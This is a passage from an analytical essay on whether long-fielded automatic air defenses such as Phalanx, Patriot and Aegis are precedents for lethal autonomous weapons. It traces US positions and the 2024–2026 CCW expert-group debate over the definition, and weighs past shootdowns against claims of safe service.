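The American submission is good evidence that governments do use air defenses in this way. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States explains that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, citing Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. It predicts that autonomous functions will be preferable to manual control in more situations as engineers improve them. In March 2026 the United States again declined to accept fixed thresholds for human judgment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

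So the understanding that Bode and Watts called "unspoken" in 2021 has now been partly stated. Other states can challenge it more easily by asking whether what suits a gun that fires at missiles also suits a weapon that seeks out vehicles.

It is harder to show that the standard has fallen. Phalanx and Patriot had automatic modes from the start, and the US Army raised the standard after 2003 by requiring consent to each Patriot engagement. Because the rules of engagement are mostly secret, outsiders cannot compare what a navy allowed in 1985 with what it allows now against the same threat. Accepting automatic fire against a sea-skimming missile may also be correct.

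In its submission, the United States also agrees with its critics that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends is exercising little, if any, judgment. Bode and Watts make nearly the same complaint about Patriot. As a remedy, they want a treaty to require that operators understand the system and the situation and can question the system's choices, while the United States thinks a focus on "control" obscures the real problems. It argues that automation can improve judgment by freeing people from routine tasks, and cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

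A system that keeps pilots from flying into the ground is a weak comparison for a weapon. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the computer rarely has to guess what the pilot intends. A computer choosing targets has to judge intent correctly each time.

### Air defenses in the UN talks

Diplomats have argued about this comparison in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which it first had to define. The chair's briefing to UN consultations in May 2025, the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, treated the inclusion of existing defensive systems as controversial.

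*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, described weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Whether Phalanx fits this description depends on what "identify" means. Phalanx does not determine whose object it has detected before firing, so if the word requires that, the gun might fall outside the definition because it checks less than other weapons do. Phalanx probably qualifies if the word means only detecting and classifying an object, as Algeria's delegate used it.

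Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts the general description of autonomous weapons but warns that the word "identify" could narrow it. Pakistan feared that a state would say its weapon identifies nothing and only acts on data people loaded earlier. The draft tried to prevent this by adding that a weapon still fits the description when an operator sets its target parameters.

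The sharpest disagreement over older weapons came on 2 March 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the American delegate saying that lethal autonomous weapons include systems states have used "for decades and without legal controversy". The delegate's examples were air defenses, close-in guns, loitering munitions (the class that includes Harpy) and active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle.

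China wanted long-existing conventional weapons left out. Turkey worried that counting weapons that only damage objects would bring in many automated systems nobody had meant to regulate. Russia proposed replacing "target" with "manpower", which, read literally, might exclude a gun that fires at missiles.

Older weapons such as Phalanx can escape strict rules whether or not an agreement covers them. If it covers Phalanx, every navy that depends on the gun has a reason to oppose strict rules. Leaving Phalanx out allows strict rules for other weapons, but then nobody has to explain why a function that is acceptable in an old gun is unacceptable in a new drone.

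Norway suggested a way around this. Its delegate said the definition can be broad because it restricts nothing by itself, and later parts of the text can treat different weapons differently. Norway also thought that current systems whose targets people set in advance would easily meet the draft's requirement for human judgment and control. That may be too optimistic. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would have met the requirement only if setting the criteria years earlier is enough, and Canada told the same meeting that setting target parameters is not sufficient human involvement.

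States cited air defenses that morning as examples of a familiar technology, but none discussed what had gone wrong with them. No state mentioned a shootdown. Even Iran's delegate, whom the chair interrupted for speaking about the current war, did not bring up flight 655.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations. At that session, Turkey stated for the record that references to control should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At the review conference in November, states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News reports that they did not commit to binding rules. More than 100 states had pushed for a new law because they think autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays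 a Guardian report.

### Whether either side can have it both ways

The claim that autonomy in weapons is nothing new depends on newer weapons resembling Phalanx or Patriot. If they are similar enough for the older systems' years of safe service to count, the accidents count too.

One can still exclude particular accidents from the record, as long as the same test applies to the successes. The usual defense of Aegis in the *Vincennes* case is that a person fired the missiles, so the shootdown is not evidence about autonomous fire. That is a fair reason to exclude it, but then every other missile that an Aegis crew fired by hand has to be excluded too, and nobody has published how many firings would remain.

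Another reason to discount an accident is that its cause is gone. The Army replaced the standby setting that failed near Karbala, so that exact sequence of events should not happen again, and it has no obvious counterpart in a Harpy. But again, some successes are just as specific to the old weapon. Patriot hit Iraqi missiles in 2003 partly because ballistic missiles, unlike tanks, follow predictable paths.

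The American position passes part of this test. The United States mainly argues that existing law already permits and regulates these weapons, and an accident does not refute that. It also does not contradict itself when it calls autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons". It is referring to people's reliance on them to choose targets, and people rely on a Phalanx in automatic mode for this just as they do on newer weapons.

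American diplomats count weapons that have been in service for decades as lethal autonomous weapons. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that senior defense officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any. The officials may define the term more narrowly than the diplomats do. If so, the Navy's experience with Phalanx is weaker evidence about the weapons the officials mean.

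Critics who cite the Patriot shootdowns as evidence about newer weapons, too, have to accept some similarity between those weapons and the Patriot. If newer weapons were entirely unprecedented, the shootdowns would not be evidence about them.

Scharre shows how to do this consistently. In his view, people may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons by using them only in limited, controlled settings. As a weapon becomes more complex, its operators find it harder to predict when it will fail. The old and new weapons then differ in degree, and accidents with those that are easier to manage are a reason for concern about those that are harder. But he has to show that each difference between them makes the newer weapons' risks harder to manage. Most of the differences described above do, though the pressure to shoot first is probably lower for an attacker.

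Much of the Patriot evidence is about crews who trusted a wrong label. A Harpy has no crew to mislead, so that evidence applies mainly to weapons that keep a supervisor, such as Bullfrog. This is another limit that critics seldom mention. For a weapon without a supervisor, the computer's errors are what matter, and little about them is public.

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) gives a warning that goes further than its evidence. Published days after the three F-15s went down, it calls the loss a "chilling reminder" of what could happen as AI spreads through the defense industry. But it also acknowledges that the cause could have been software, human error or both, and that a Kuwaiti fighter might have fired. If a pilot shot the jets down, the case supports a warning about human error at least as well as one about AI.

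The conduct of the armed forces is the part of the record that carries over most easily to newer weapons, because the same organizations will buy, test and run them. The Navy's practice of trying out firing rules on harmless traffic would suit a drone as well as a cruiser. The Army's neglect of known faults could carry over too. A Small Wars Journal article proposes giving teams that test military AI the power to block a system, because under current practice a program manager can acknowledge their findings, call the risk acceptable and field the system anyway.
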